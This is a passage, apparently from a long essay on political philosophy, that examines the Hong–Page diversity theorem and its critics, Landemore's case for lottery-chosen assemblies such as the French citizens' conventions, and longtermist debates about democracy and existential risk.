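5. A solver gains nothing from a second attempt at the same problem.
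6. No solver reaches the best state from every start.
7. For every state except the best one, at least one solver moves on from it.
8. One solver has a higher average than any other.
9. Team members take turns and stop only when all of them are stuck at the same state.
10. There are unlimited copies of each solver, so the same one can appear in a team many times.
11. The random team and the pool that supplies the best solvers come from separate draws, and each can be as large as the result requires.

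Hong and Page state most of these assumptions, but not that values never tie. They also don't mention copies as an assumption, though their way of drawing solvers requires them. In popular accounts, Page has reduced the list to four conditions: the problem is hard, the solvers are smart, they are diverse, and the team and the pool are large enough. Romaniega points out that the condition Page calls "smart" requires only that someone could write down the states where each solver gets stuck. A solver that always moved to the worst state would satisfy it.

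Under the full set of assumptions, Hong and Page prove that with probability one there are an N₁ and a larger N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperform the best N₁ solvers from a separate draw of N.

The proof has two halves. Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest solver. For any state that is not the best, each draw has at least probability m of producing someone who can move on from it. The probability that all n members of a random team are stuck at that state is therefore at most

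$$(1-m)^n$$

which shrinks to zero as the team grows, so a large random team almost certainly reaches the best state from every start. The other half concerns the pool. If it is large enough, the single best solver turns up more than N₁ times, so the "best N₁" are all copies of it. Copies add nothing to one another, and no solver is perfect alone, so this team falls short.

In the four-state example, suppose each draw is equally likely to produce any of the three solvers. A random team of ten contains both solver 1 and solver 2 with probability 0.965, and a team with both always finds d. A pool of 100 almost certainly contains more than ten copies of solver 1, so the ten best are all copies of solver 1, and that team averages 0.75.

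### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment, which many readers find more persuasive than the proof. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This solver checks the next point clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four points ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

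There are 1,320 such lists. Hong and Page ranked them by average result, formed one team from the ten best and another from ten at random, and had each team work as a relay. In one typical run, the ten best scored 87.1 individually and 93.2 as a team. The random ten scored 85.6 individually and 94.7 as a team. The averages over 50 runs were:

| Team | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
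|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

They found similar patterns when they varied the size of the circle, the number of steps in a list and the longest step.

A replication in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why the random team wins. On one of their random circles, the nine best solvers were similar to one another, such as (12, 4, 5), (12, 5, 4) and (5, 12, 4), and used only five different step lengths between them. Nine random solvers use about eleven of the twelve possible step lengths on average. A team gets stuck at a point if it is higher than every point the members can check from it. The chance that a random point is like this is about one in six with five step lengths and about one in twelve with eleven.

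The effect is reliable but small. Grim and colleagues found that nine random solvers beat the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 random circles, with average scores of 94.82 and 92.53. Ability also varies little among the solvers. In Hong and Page's typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random lowered members' average ability very little. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect holds in groups where some members are far worse than others.

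### Thompson's critique

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both the theorem and the simulation. Her first counterexample has two states, b and c, with the same value and a third, d, that is better. Solver 1 is stuck at both b and c. Solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 3 moves from c back to b. Someone can always move, as Hong and Page's diversity assumption requires, but nobody reaches d. Solver 1 does as well alone as any team, so the theorem as published was false.

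The error was real, but it is easy to fix and has little consequence. Page replied in a 2015 letter that his condition required somebody to find a state of higher value. Romaniega objects that Page's book words the condition differently, but he accepts that the theorem holds with this wording. Thompson's repair, which rules out ties, also works. Daniel Kuehn (2017) proposed a tie-breaking rule, arguing that shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still reach the till. Romaniega notes that this does not answer the objection, because choosing between b and c brings nobody closer to d.

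Thompson's more serious charge is that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with dice. Each face of a die stands for one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six, and these throws form the "diverse" team. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the "best" team is fifty copies of that solver. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers, including the best, with the best solver alone. An employer choosing 20 people out of 1,000 does not face this choice, because the applicants are not identical copies of one another.

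This objection stands because the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its assumptions that somebody can always improve on a suboptimal state and that the best solver cannot always succeed. A theorem can be easy and still be useful, but this one adds little to its premises. Condorcet's theorem adds more, because it shows how quickly reliability grows with group size, which few people would guess from its premises.

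The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation. It assumes that at least one solver can move on from every state except the best. Thompson points out that on the circle, all the solvers get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within 20 steps clockwise. With 2,000 random points, the highest is that close only about 1% of the time. Thompson thinks the simulation shows only the known power of random algorithms. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

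Grim and colleagues have a good answer to Thompson's objection. Hong and Page count two lists of step lengths as fully diverse if they differ in every position, as (5, 6, 9), (9, 5, 6) and (6, 9, 5) do. But solvers using these three lists check the same steps and get stuck at the same points, so as a team they do no better than whichever goes first. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose members covered as many step lengths as possible, and these clearly outperformed random teams. One of them, Daniel Singer, put the conclusion in the title of another paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Thompson was right that Hong and Page measured diversity badly, but randomness was not responsible for their result.

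### When the best are experts

On a completely random circle, a solver who does well on one problem has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues found that each step length turned up about equally often among the best solvers across 100 random circles. They therefore think it more accurate to call the best solvers the luckiest. By contrast, a real expert on fuel economy can judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

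To model expertise, they smoothed the circle by giving random values to points some distance apart and joining them with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. A smoothing factor of 4 means that these points are four steps apart on average. They then repeated the contest with teams of nine. The random team won below a factor of about 4, and the team of the best solvers won above it. At a factor of 6, the best solvers had a small but consistent advantage, scoring 0.760 against the random team's 0.756.

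A solver's score on one of these smoother circles also predicted its score on another. The best lists nearly always contained step lengths 1 and 12, because a step of 1 climbs a slope to its top and a step of 12 jumps over a valley. Random teams did better than the best solvers mainly on problems where no solver could be called an expert.

Random teams can still beat experts on smooth problems. With a smoothing factor of 8, they came out ahead again once step lengths could go up to 24. As a rough rule, diversity wins if the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. Increasing team size also favours diversity over ability. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when the problem is rugged enough and there are many ways of searching.

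It is hard to say where political problems fall on this map, because nobody has a way to measure the smoothness of a policy question. A tax rate of 21% has much the same effects as one of 20%, which suggests a smooth problem, but there are many ways to approach tax policy. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence about whether or when it does.

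### Romaniega's counterexamples

Romaniega removes other assumptions one at a time. He shows that two solvers can tie for best even when no two states have the same value, although Hong and Page wrote that the best solver would then be unique. Suppose the states a, b, c and d have values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver moves only from c to d, and another moves only from a and b to c. Each averages 0.625 over the four starting states, so they tie for best. Together they reach d from every start, so no random team can beat them.

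Hong and Page could fairly answer that an exact tie like this almost never happens, but the example shows how much the result depends on copies. If c were worth 0.49 instead of 0.5, the first solver would be the best by a tiny margin. In a large enough pool, the "best" team would then consist entirely of copies of that solver and average 0.625. It would leave out the runner-up, who is almost as good and would make the team perfect, so no sensible employer would choose a team this way.

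The theorem no longer holds in general if nobody can appear in a team twice. In the four-state example, the two best solvers are then solver 1 and one of the other two, which tie for second place. If a coin flip decides between them, the best pair averages 0.875, compared with 0.854 for a random pair. The assumption that copies add nothing is also doubtful. It implies that a hundred Terence Taos would get no further with a mathematical problem than one, though they could divide up the work.

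Romaniega then proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, which he calls "ability trumps diversity". He allows for disagreement by ending the discussion if one member moves the team to a new state and the next moves it straight back. No member of the able team ever makes things worse, but in most states only one member has anything new to offer. The members of the diverse team can between them find every possible improvement on almost every state, but one member makes one particular state worse. The able team always reaches the best state, and the diverse team sometimes doesn't.

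We can see his result in the four-state example by adding a fourth solver who moves the team from c back to b. The team starts at b, and solver 2 moves it to c. If solver 1 speaks next, the team reaches d, but if the new solver speaks before solver 1, the team returns to b and gives up.

This reverse theorem is as contrived as the original. It assumes that for every state, someone on the able team can improve it, which is a kind of diversity, and the diverse team's disadvantage may be tiny. Romaniega uses the theorem to show, successfully, that the conclusion follows from the choice of assumptions, and he doesn't claim that it tells us anything about society. The theorem also shows which assumption matters most for politics, which is that no participant ever makes things worse. That assumption makes including everyone safe by definition in Hong and Page's model, but real participants can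 persuade a group to abandon a good idea.

The shared value function is just as restrictive. Romaniega observes that it limits the model to technical problems, because people with different values will not agree on which of two states is better. A patient hoping for a new drug and a worker expecting to lose her job could each regard the other's improvement as a step backwards, so the relay might never end.

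### Models without copies

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a modest reading of Hong and Page. He argues that their model shows it isn't a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals, even if that holds for relay teams. This claim survives the criticism because a single counterexample is enough to establish it, and the pair of weaker solvers in the four-state example is one.

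The mathematicians Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), propose a model in which able people can have different skills. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 in each of, say, twenty skills, and that strength is the probability of making progress with the skill. Only some skills help with a given problem, and the fewer that help, the harder the problem is. If two people share a skill, the team fails with it only when both fail, so two people with strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75.

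In this model more ability always helps, and so does more diversity if individual ability stays the same. The trade-off between them depends on the problem. Suppose one team has two people with the same two skills, each at strength 0.7, and another has two people with two skills each, none shared, all at strength 0.5. If only one of the twenty skills would help, the able team succeeds 9.1% of the time and the varied team 10%. If all twenty would help, the able team succeeds 99.2% of the time and the varied team 93.8%. So in this example diversity matters more on harder problems, where fewer skills would help.

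Geller and Misiurewicz find that diversity matters even more in defence, because a defender has to stop every line of attack. Say there are twenty lines of attack, and two defenders are each 70% reliable against ten of them. If both cover the same ten, they will stop an attack along two random lines 20% of the time. If they cover different lines, they will stop it 49% of the time. This could apply to the AI company's safeguards, if many people are trying to get round them in different ways. But the varied team does well only because its members are skilled at what they cover, so people who bring a new approach that doesn't work add nothing.

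Research on real groups is mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier studies found that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. This seems to conflict with Geller and Misiurewicz's example, but the example leaves out people with no useful skill, and many people have none on hard technical problems.

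The relay is not always the best way for a group to work. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments with people to compare solvers who build on each other's work with solvers who work separately and then keep the group's best solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Keeping the best solution also requires people to recognise it. *The more the merrier?* (2018) reports that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

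### The diversity prediction theorem

Page also defends diversity with a result about estimates, often cited alongside the first theorem. In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page argues that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high ability at prediction as well as at problem solving. Suppose that n people guess a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i guesses sᵢ, and c is the average guess. Then

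$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which Page calls their diversity. This follows from algebra and holds for any set of guesses.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 12, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, which average 14.67. The guesses differ from their average by 4, 0 and 4, so their variance is 32/3, or 10.67. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, 14.67 − 10.67 = 4.

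Because the variance of the guesses is never negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. It can still be larger than that of its best member. Landemore has read the formula as giving ability and diversity equal weight, since a unit more of variance appears to reduce the crowd's error as much as a unit less of average error. But changing the variance requires changing somebody's guess, which usually changes the average error too.

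| Guesses (true value 10) | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 16 | 14.67 | 10.67 | 4.00 |
| 8, 12, 22 | 50.67 | 34.67 | 16.00 |
| 4, 12, 16 | 25.33 | 24.89 | 0.44 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.00 |
| 15, 16, 17 | 36.67 | 0.67 | 36.00 |

Raising the highest guess from 16 to 22 more than triples the variance and makes the crowd less accurate. But lowering the lowest guess from 8 to 4 more than doubles the variance and makes the crowd more accurate, because the new error cancels more of the others. Three accurate people who guess 8, 10 and 12 have little diversity, yet their average is exactly right. The last group resembles voters who have all read the same misleading report. Their guesses are so similar that averaging them corrects almost nothing.

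Romaniega points out another difference between the two terms. The crowd's error can never exceed the average individual error, so enough ability guarantees a good estimate, but diversity does not. Since the crowd's squared error cannot be negative, the variance can never exceed the average individual error, so a group with very diverse guesses must include people who are far from the truth.

In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members are inaccurate and their diversity is small. The guesses 8, 12 and 22 are a counterexample when the true value is 10. Their diversity is large, yet their average, 14, is twice as far from the truth as two of the guesses. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that choosing the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate, and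 recommends comparing whole groups instead. An organisation can do that if it has records of each person's past forecasts, but few electorates have such records.

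## Open democracy: from the theorems to randomly selected assemblies

In *Democratic Reason*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, uses Hong and Page's work to argue that a whole people tends to decide better than any few of its members. Her later books, *Open Democracy* and *Politics Without Politicians*, describe institutions in which ordinary citizens, mostly chosen by lot, would make the laws. If her argument works, a society doesn't have to choose between including everyone and deciding well.

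### The argument of *Democratic Reason*

Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, gives a short version of the argument. Together with her other writings, it comes to this:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers, by an independent standard.
2. Nobody can foresee which problems a country will face over the next few years, or whose way of thinking will solve them.
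3. When a group solves problems by discussion, its cognitive diversity matters more than its members' ability. When it makes predictions by voting, the two matter equally.
4. Larger groups usually think more diversely.
5. So discussion open to everyone, followed by a majority vote, is more likely to find good answers than rule by a few, however able they are.

This conclusion is much stronger than Estlund's claim that democracy does better than chance, and it gives Landemore a different answer to epistocrats. Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule, while Landemore thinks that, across the full range of political questions, nobody knows better than the group.

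She extends the argument from diversity to group size in what she calls the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem". If diversity matters more than ability, and including more people is the easiest way to get diversity, then a larger group will tend to be smarter even if the newcomers lower its average ability. She adds that members must be reasonably competent, and that longer meetings, misunderstandings or conflicts of value must not cancel the gain.

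*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012) illustrates the idea with a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers kept attacking people after dark. The police posted a car, which stopped the muggings only while it was there. At a meeting, somebody proposed installing lights, but a city technician said a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting difficult. Somebody else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said they cost too much, and another participant suggested applying for federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

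The story shows the kind of relay Hong and Page describe, with a good result. But everyone at the meeting wanted the same thing and could see that lamps were better than a patrol car. The group also needed the technician and the accountant, without whom it might have chosen lights that the city could not wire or afford. The example therefore supports bringing residents and specialists together at least as much as it supports adding people.

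### Testing the steps

A larger randomly drawn group is more likely to include someone with the perspective needed to solve a problem. If a share s of the population has that perspective, the chance that at least one of n members has it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of people with the perspective | 12 members | 150 members | 500 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 78% | 99% |
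| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 39% |

A random group of 150 people is as good as a whole nation at supplying a common perspective. Even 500 will probably not include anyone with a rare one, but an organizer who knew where to look could invite someone who has it. Landemore's inference that larger groups are more diverse is therefore a fair rule of thumb when nobody knows where to look, and a poor one otherwise.

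Assemblies often end with a vote between two options, and the Hong–Page theorem doesn't apply there either. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold in such a vote. The theorem assumes that somebody can move on from the worse option and that nobody always ends at the best one. With only two options, anyone who can move on from the worse one always ends at the best. The theorem can at most apply to the discussion that produces a proposal, while the group still has many possibilities in view.

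For the vote itself, Landemore relies on Page's formula for crowds. If one voter judges presidential candidates on social policy and another on the economy, she expects their mistakes to offset each other. The guesses in the last section showed that mistakes do not always offset each other. She grants that a prejudice most voters share will make the majority choose worse than a citizen picked at random, but thinks this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. That seems too optimistic, since a free press does not prevent most people from relying on the same misleading source.

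Discussion filters out bad ideas only if people recognise good ones. Landemore assumes what theorists call an oracle, meaning that everybody can recognise a better solution once somebody proposes it. She defends this with a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. About 90% of people get it wrong alone, but about 95% accept the right answer once somebody explains it. Political proposals are rarely so easy to check, since nobody at a meeting can verify, for example, that a pension reform will still be affordable in forty years.

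Benson (2021) therefore drops the oracle in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* and builds a model in which each additional person of the same cognitive type adds less. In this model, random selection still makes better use of diversity than elections or epistocracy. But Benson concludes that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every non-democratic alternative, so the purely epistemic argument for it is insufficient.

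### Romaniega's charge

Romaniega goes further and calls Landemore's argument invalid and unsound, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises and that the premises aren't credible.

The charge of invalidity concerns what Landemore takes the theorem to prove. She has written that, under the right conditions, a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". But the theorem compares the random group with many copies of a single Einstein. The random group will usually include him too, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that it wins. She follows Page's short list of conditions, which leaves out the copies, and suggests that a large pool of applicants is required to make the random team diverse.

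Romaniega also challenges the soundness of Landemore's argument. He argues that if the Hong–Page framework is a fair model of politics, so is his own theorem within it, in which the able team wins. Landemore must then give up the framework, give up Hong and Page's assumptions, or explain why his assumptions are less plausible than theirs, though his don't require copies or perfect agreement. He also finds a contradiction between Hong and Page's assumptions, which imply that the group always agrees unanimously on the best answer, and Landemore's statement that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity, which is why she adds a majority vote.

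Landemore's answers to other critics partly address this. She describes her argument as an idealised model that applies to real democracies only as far as they approximate its conditions, and that can serve as a benchmark for reform. A model can leave out disagreement without denying that it exists, so the contradiction does not defeat her argument. But this defence doesn't help with the trilemma. Two idealised models lead to opposite conclusions, and nothing in either shows which is closer to a real parliament, so Romaniega is right that the theorem cannot support Landemore's conclusion.

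They also disagree about what an uninformed participant does to a discussion. Landemore, arguing against Brennan, holds that one more uninformed voice may delay the outcome but will not pollute it, since the discussion weeds out bad input. Romaniega replies that she assumes this instead of showing it. If nobody knows who will turn out to be competent, some of the people included may lead the group away from a good solution. He would change her rule to one that includes everyone above some threshold of ability, which makes it an argument for a version of epistocracy. In practice, he suggests giving everyone at least one vote and some people more. This is close to Mill's plan, and Estlund's demographic objection applies to both.

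### What uncertainty supports by itself

Landemore's premise that nobody can foresee political problems doesn't depend on any theorem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country will face one of ten kinds of problem, all equally likely. A panel of specialists solves problems in its own field with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3, while a mixed assembly solves every kind with probability 0.6. The specialists succeed 36% of the time on average, so the mixed assembly is the better choice for a body that must handle whichever problem arises.

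This is also her reason for choosing members by lot. Millions of people can't practically debate together, so some have to deliberate for the rest. Elections tend to favour the wealthy, the educated and people with the personality to run for office, who may think alike. Landemore considers picking members for their different ways of thinking instead, but doubts that anyone could do it well. An assembly with extra economists might be better on recessions but too lenient towards banks, and one with extra environmentalists might spend too freely. A lottery avoids having to guess which categories matter. It gives up the chance to raise members' average ability but preserves the variety of the population.

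She also considers the risk of a disastrous draw. If a quarter of the population were white supremacists, a random assembly of 50 would have a white supremacist majority only 0.0038% of the time. With a new draw every four years, it would take about 73,000 years for the chance of at least one such assembly to reach 50%. But if they were 40% of the population, the chance in a single draw would be nearly 6%. And if 60% of people share a false belief, an assembly of 150 will start with a mistaken majority about 99% of the time. Random selection protects against a minority's errors, but only what members learn afterwards can correct errors that most people share.

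The argument from uncertainty weakens once the problem is known. In the invented example, specialists convened after the problem appeared would succeed 90% of the time. Landemore accepts that if a country knew it would face an economic crisis, it would want an assembly with economists of rival schools. A 2001 Australian deliberative poll on the fate of Aboriginal people intentionally overrepresented them. Most real citizens' assemblies receive a single topic in advance, so her argument fits them less well than it fits an all-purpose chamber. No modern country has chosen such a chamber by lot.

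Uncertainty also doesn't rule out a lottery restricted to people who pass a modest test, which might keep most of the variety. Landemore replies that the average citizen already seems competent enough. Her evidence includes the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly of 2004, which spent months working out a sophisticated proposal for electoral reform. Her case for choosing a general-purpose legislature by lottery rather than election therefore holds up fairly well without the theorem, but her case for preferring lay people to specialists on a known question does not.

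### The open mini-public

*Open Democracy* rests on five principles: participation rights, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency. The central institution is the open mini-public, an assembly of between 150 and about a thousand people, drawn by lot and free to take up any subject. Members serve for an extended period and are then replaced. People outside the assembly can make proposals, refer laws for reconsideration, contribute ideas and arguments through a permanent online platform, and vote in referendums on central issues. Elections become optional. Landemore would accept an elected executive so long as it was clearly subordinate to the legislature.

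In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore argues that today's democracies are legitimate oligarchies, in which people consent to rule by the few, rather than broken versions of popular rule. She has also become more radical about who should run an assembly. She came to this view in France, where she observed one national citizens' assembly and helped to govern another. In an interview with Claudia Chwalisz, also titled *Politics Without Politicians*, she said that the organisers of a Connecticut assembly on property taxes planned to give up their votes partway through, after which the citizens would choose the experts, the format and how to use the time.

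### The French conventions

In 2019 the French government asked 150 people, drawn by lot, how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met over several months and heard from experts. President Macron promised to submit their recommendations to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. Landemore regards them as citizen legislators in practice, because they could set the legislative agenda, as the prime minister does, but did not have the final say.

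She estimates that at least 25% of their recommendations became law. Chwalisz cites a review that followed the recommendations one by one and found that the vast majority reached legislation in some form. The two estimates may be compatible, since a weakened measure can count as a success or a failure. Both measure the recommendations' influence rather than their quality, since a proposal can become law and do nothing for the climate, and a sound one can fail in parliament.

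In polls, a majority of the public supported 13 of the convention's 14 main proposals. The exception was a lower speed limit on motorways, which also had the least support inside the convention. This is good evidence that the members' views resembled the public's, but not that the measures would have met the target at a reasonable cost. Testing that would require comparing the measures with what parliament or a panel of experts would have proposed given the same time.

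One piece of evidence about the members' judgement is their decision against a referendum, which they made because they believed the public would vote their proposals down. Landemore thinks social media misled them. If so, they shared an error that enlarging a group doesn't correct. But their caution may have been sensible, because support in a poll can fall during a campaign. The political scientist Christopher Achen notes that British Columbia's voters heavily rejected an assembly's electoral reform in two later referendums, when they had heard more about it than in the first.

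The end-of-life convention, which met from December 2022 to April 2023, had 184 members. The government asked whether existing support for dying people suited the situations people faced or needed to change. About three quarters of the members voted to allow some form of active assistance in dying. Their answer can't be tested for correctness because the question is mostly one of value, so the convention can be judged only on how it reached that answer.

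Its record there was mixed. When a member asked why this convention had less power than the climate one, the president of the National Assembly replied that its members had no legitimacy to decide. A governance committee, on which Landemore sat, made many of the procedural decisions. One former member later wrote that the citizens had so little control that they never learned to govern themselves, and that they let the facilitators write the report because they didn't trust one another. Landemore concludes that citizens should run their own assemblies. The episode also shows that a group can have a wide range of views and still fail to use them, and she now thinks collective intelligence depends on members first forming a bond. She had seen such bonds at the climate convention, where people on opposite sides discussed a 28-hour working week without insulting one another.

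### Accountability and elections

Voters who dislike a law can vote out the politicians who passed it, but they cannot vote out assembly members who were chosen by lot and have finished serving. In a symposium on *Open Democracy*, the legal scholar Ethan Leib says that members of such an assembly are accountable to one another because they must answer each other's arguments, but that this may not be enough. He compares them with jurors, who work under a judge and understand that they are not voting on their own behalf. In the French climate convention, 35% of members said they spoke only in their own name. Leib would have members take an oath and would keep some outside check on their decisions. Landemore welcomes the comparison and promises to learn from it, but doesn't say who would provide the check.

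A defender of lotteries can also question how much accountability elections provide. *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's argument that elections hold politicians to account only if voters monitor and evaluate them, which most voters know too little to do. This argument weakens the objection but does not remove it. Voters who punish governments for the weather are poor monitors, but voters who know only that things are going badly can still change their rulers peacefully.

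Joshua Cohen, also in Mansbridge's symposium, asks whether open democracy is meant to replace elected legislatures or to supplement them. Landemore answers that it is a replacement in theory but that reforms will in practice produce a mixture. She also warns that adding assemblies without reducing the power of elected bodies could lead to rival claims to legitimacy and paralysis. All of her modern cases took place with the permission of elected governments, so they may reveal little about a system without any. She points to Athens, which filled most political offices without elections, as evidence that lotteries can work alone. But she also doubts that Athenian mass meetings suit a modern economy, in which most people have to work for a living, and the same caution should apply to the Athenian lotteries.

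Peter Stone objects that rule by the people has always meant that the people act as a body, and that a system without elections leaves them no way to do so. Landemore rejects this reading. She thinks referendums are needed to make the whole system legitimate, and would let citizens start them by collecting signatures.

Achen doubts that the assemblies are representative at all. About 80% of the people drawn for an Icelandic assembly refused to take part, and over 90% refused in Canada and the Netherlands. In several cases, educated people filled more than twice their proportionate share of seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare correct much of this, that some people suggest making service compulsory like jury duty, and that elected chambers are far less representative. The comparison with elected chambers is fair, but quotas create a difficulty for her epistemic argument.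 She prefers lotteries because nobody can say in advance which categories matter, and setting a quota means making that judgement. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who refuse in ways that no quota covers, such as how far they trust institutions.

Achen and Landemore also disagree about how often governments act on assemblies' proposals. By Achen's count, Ireland's reforms on marriage, abortion and blasphemy are the only proposals from assemblies in Ireland, Iceland and three Canadian provinces that became law. Landemore cites an OECD study in which authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of 55 cases. But accepting a recommendation is easier than passing it into law, and the OECD had outcome data for only a small fraction of the hundreds of cases it has documented. Authorities that ignored an assembly may be less likely to have kept a record.

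### What a mini-public leaves out

Some political scientists who study civic organisations think that even a perfectly representative assembly would simplify the public too much. They compare it to a compressed image, which keeps the main features but loses detail. Among other things, it leaves out the parties, movements and associations in which people work out what they want and learn to bargain. People who lose in politics accept defeat partly because they expect to compete again, and an assembly that disbands after a few months cannot give them that expectation.

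Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of Muslim centres, churches, rural groups and childcare workers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another. The following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority, which no group chosen by lottery could have done.

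Landemore could reply that participation rights leave room for movements, and that organised politics is also distorted, because wealthy and educated people dominate it. She could add that the members of the climate convention formed strong attachments in a few months. These points answer the claim that mini-publics are only snapshots of opinion, but they don't show that an assembly could keep a bargain between hostile groups over decades. The objection is therefore a strong one against replacing elected legislatures, but not against adding assemblies to them, which the critics accept.

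### Deliberation with AI, and about it

Landemore has suggested that AI could help to run many mini-publics in rotation, so that much of the population would take part. She told Chwalisz that millions of people reacting to comments on a platform may produce useful information, but that she has a hard time calling it deliberation, because in deliberation everyone hears roughly the same arguments and can answer them. She would experiment with AI agents that know a person's views and do some of the work, such as listening or generating arguments. But she thinks that if citizens handed over all of it, they would lose the ability to understand the decision and end up deferring blindly to a machine. She also doubts that AI would help before the members of a group have learned to trust one another.

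If a single AI model summarised the discussions of a thousand assemblies, a flaw in its summaries would affect all of them and make them far less independent than they seemed. Using several models and letting members correct the summaries would reduce this risk.

She would also have citizens deliberate on how to govern AI. Her argument works well for questions about how AI will change work, schooling or friendship, because few people can predict the answers and useful ideas could come from anyone. It works much less well for the question of whether a company's safeguards will hold. Far fewer than one person in a thousand has ever tested such safeguards, so a random assembly would almost certainly include none of them and would depend on its witnesses. If citizens also chose the witnesses, as in the Connecticut plan, they would have to judge who was competent in a field that none of them knew.

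## Longtermist arguments for and against democracy as protection from existential risk

Landemore would like citizens to deliberate on how to govern AI. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp proposed something similar for all existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Both then worked at university institutes that study these risks. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Many people in the field are longtermists, and they disagree about whether democracy reduces this risk.

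### Whose values define the risk

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field rests on a set of beliefs that few people share, which they call the techno-utopian approach. The first is transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming beings with longer and richer lives. The second is total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being in the universe, regardless of who has it. The third is strong longtermism, which holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever has the best effects on the very distant future.

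These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. Nick Bostrom, whose papers did the most to found the field, defined existential catastrophe partly as a failure to reach technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology are existential catastrophes.

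The beliefs also affect how much people might have to sacrifice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will contain 10⁵⁴ people. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then save, on average,

$$10^{54} \times 0.01 \times 10^{-20} = 10^{32}$$

lives, vastly more than the number of people alive today. Bostrom has argued in this way, and Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such sums to excuse almost anything. In the version they published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who help to create the risks.

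Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The second survey doesn't measure how many other people would agree with transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They think it is dangerous for a whole field to rely on an unusual view when so much is uncertain, though they don't claim that such a view must be false.

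Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until a Long Reflection, a patient worldwide discussion after the worst dangers have passed. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which events threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. A transhumanist would count slower technological progress as a loss, while someone else might count it as protection. They think almost every moral view condemns extinction, so they would study its causes separately from the question of which futures are good.

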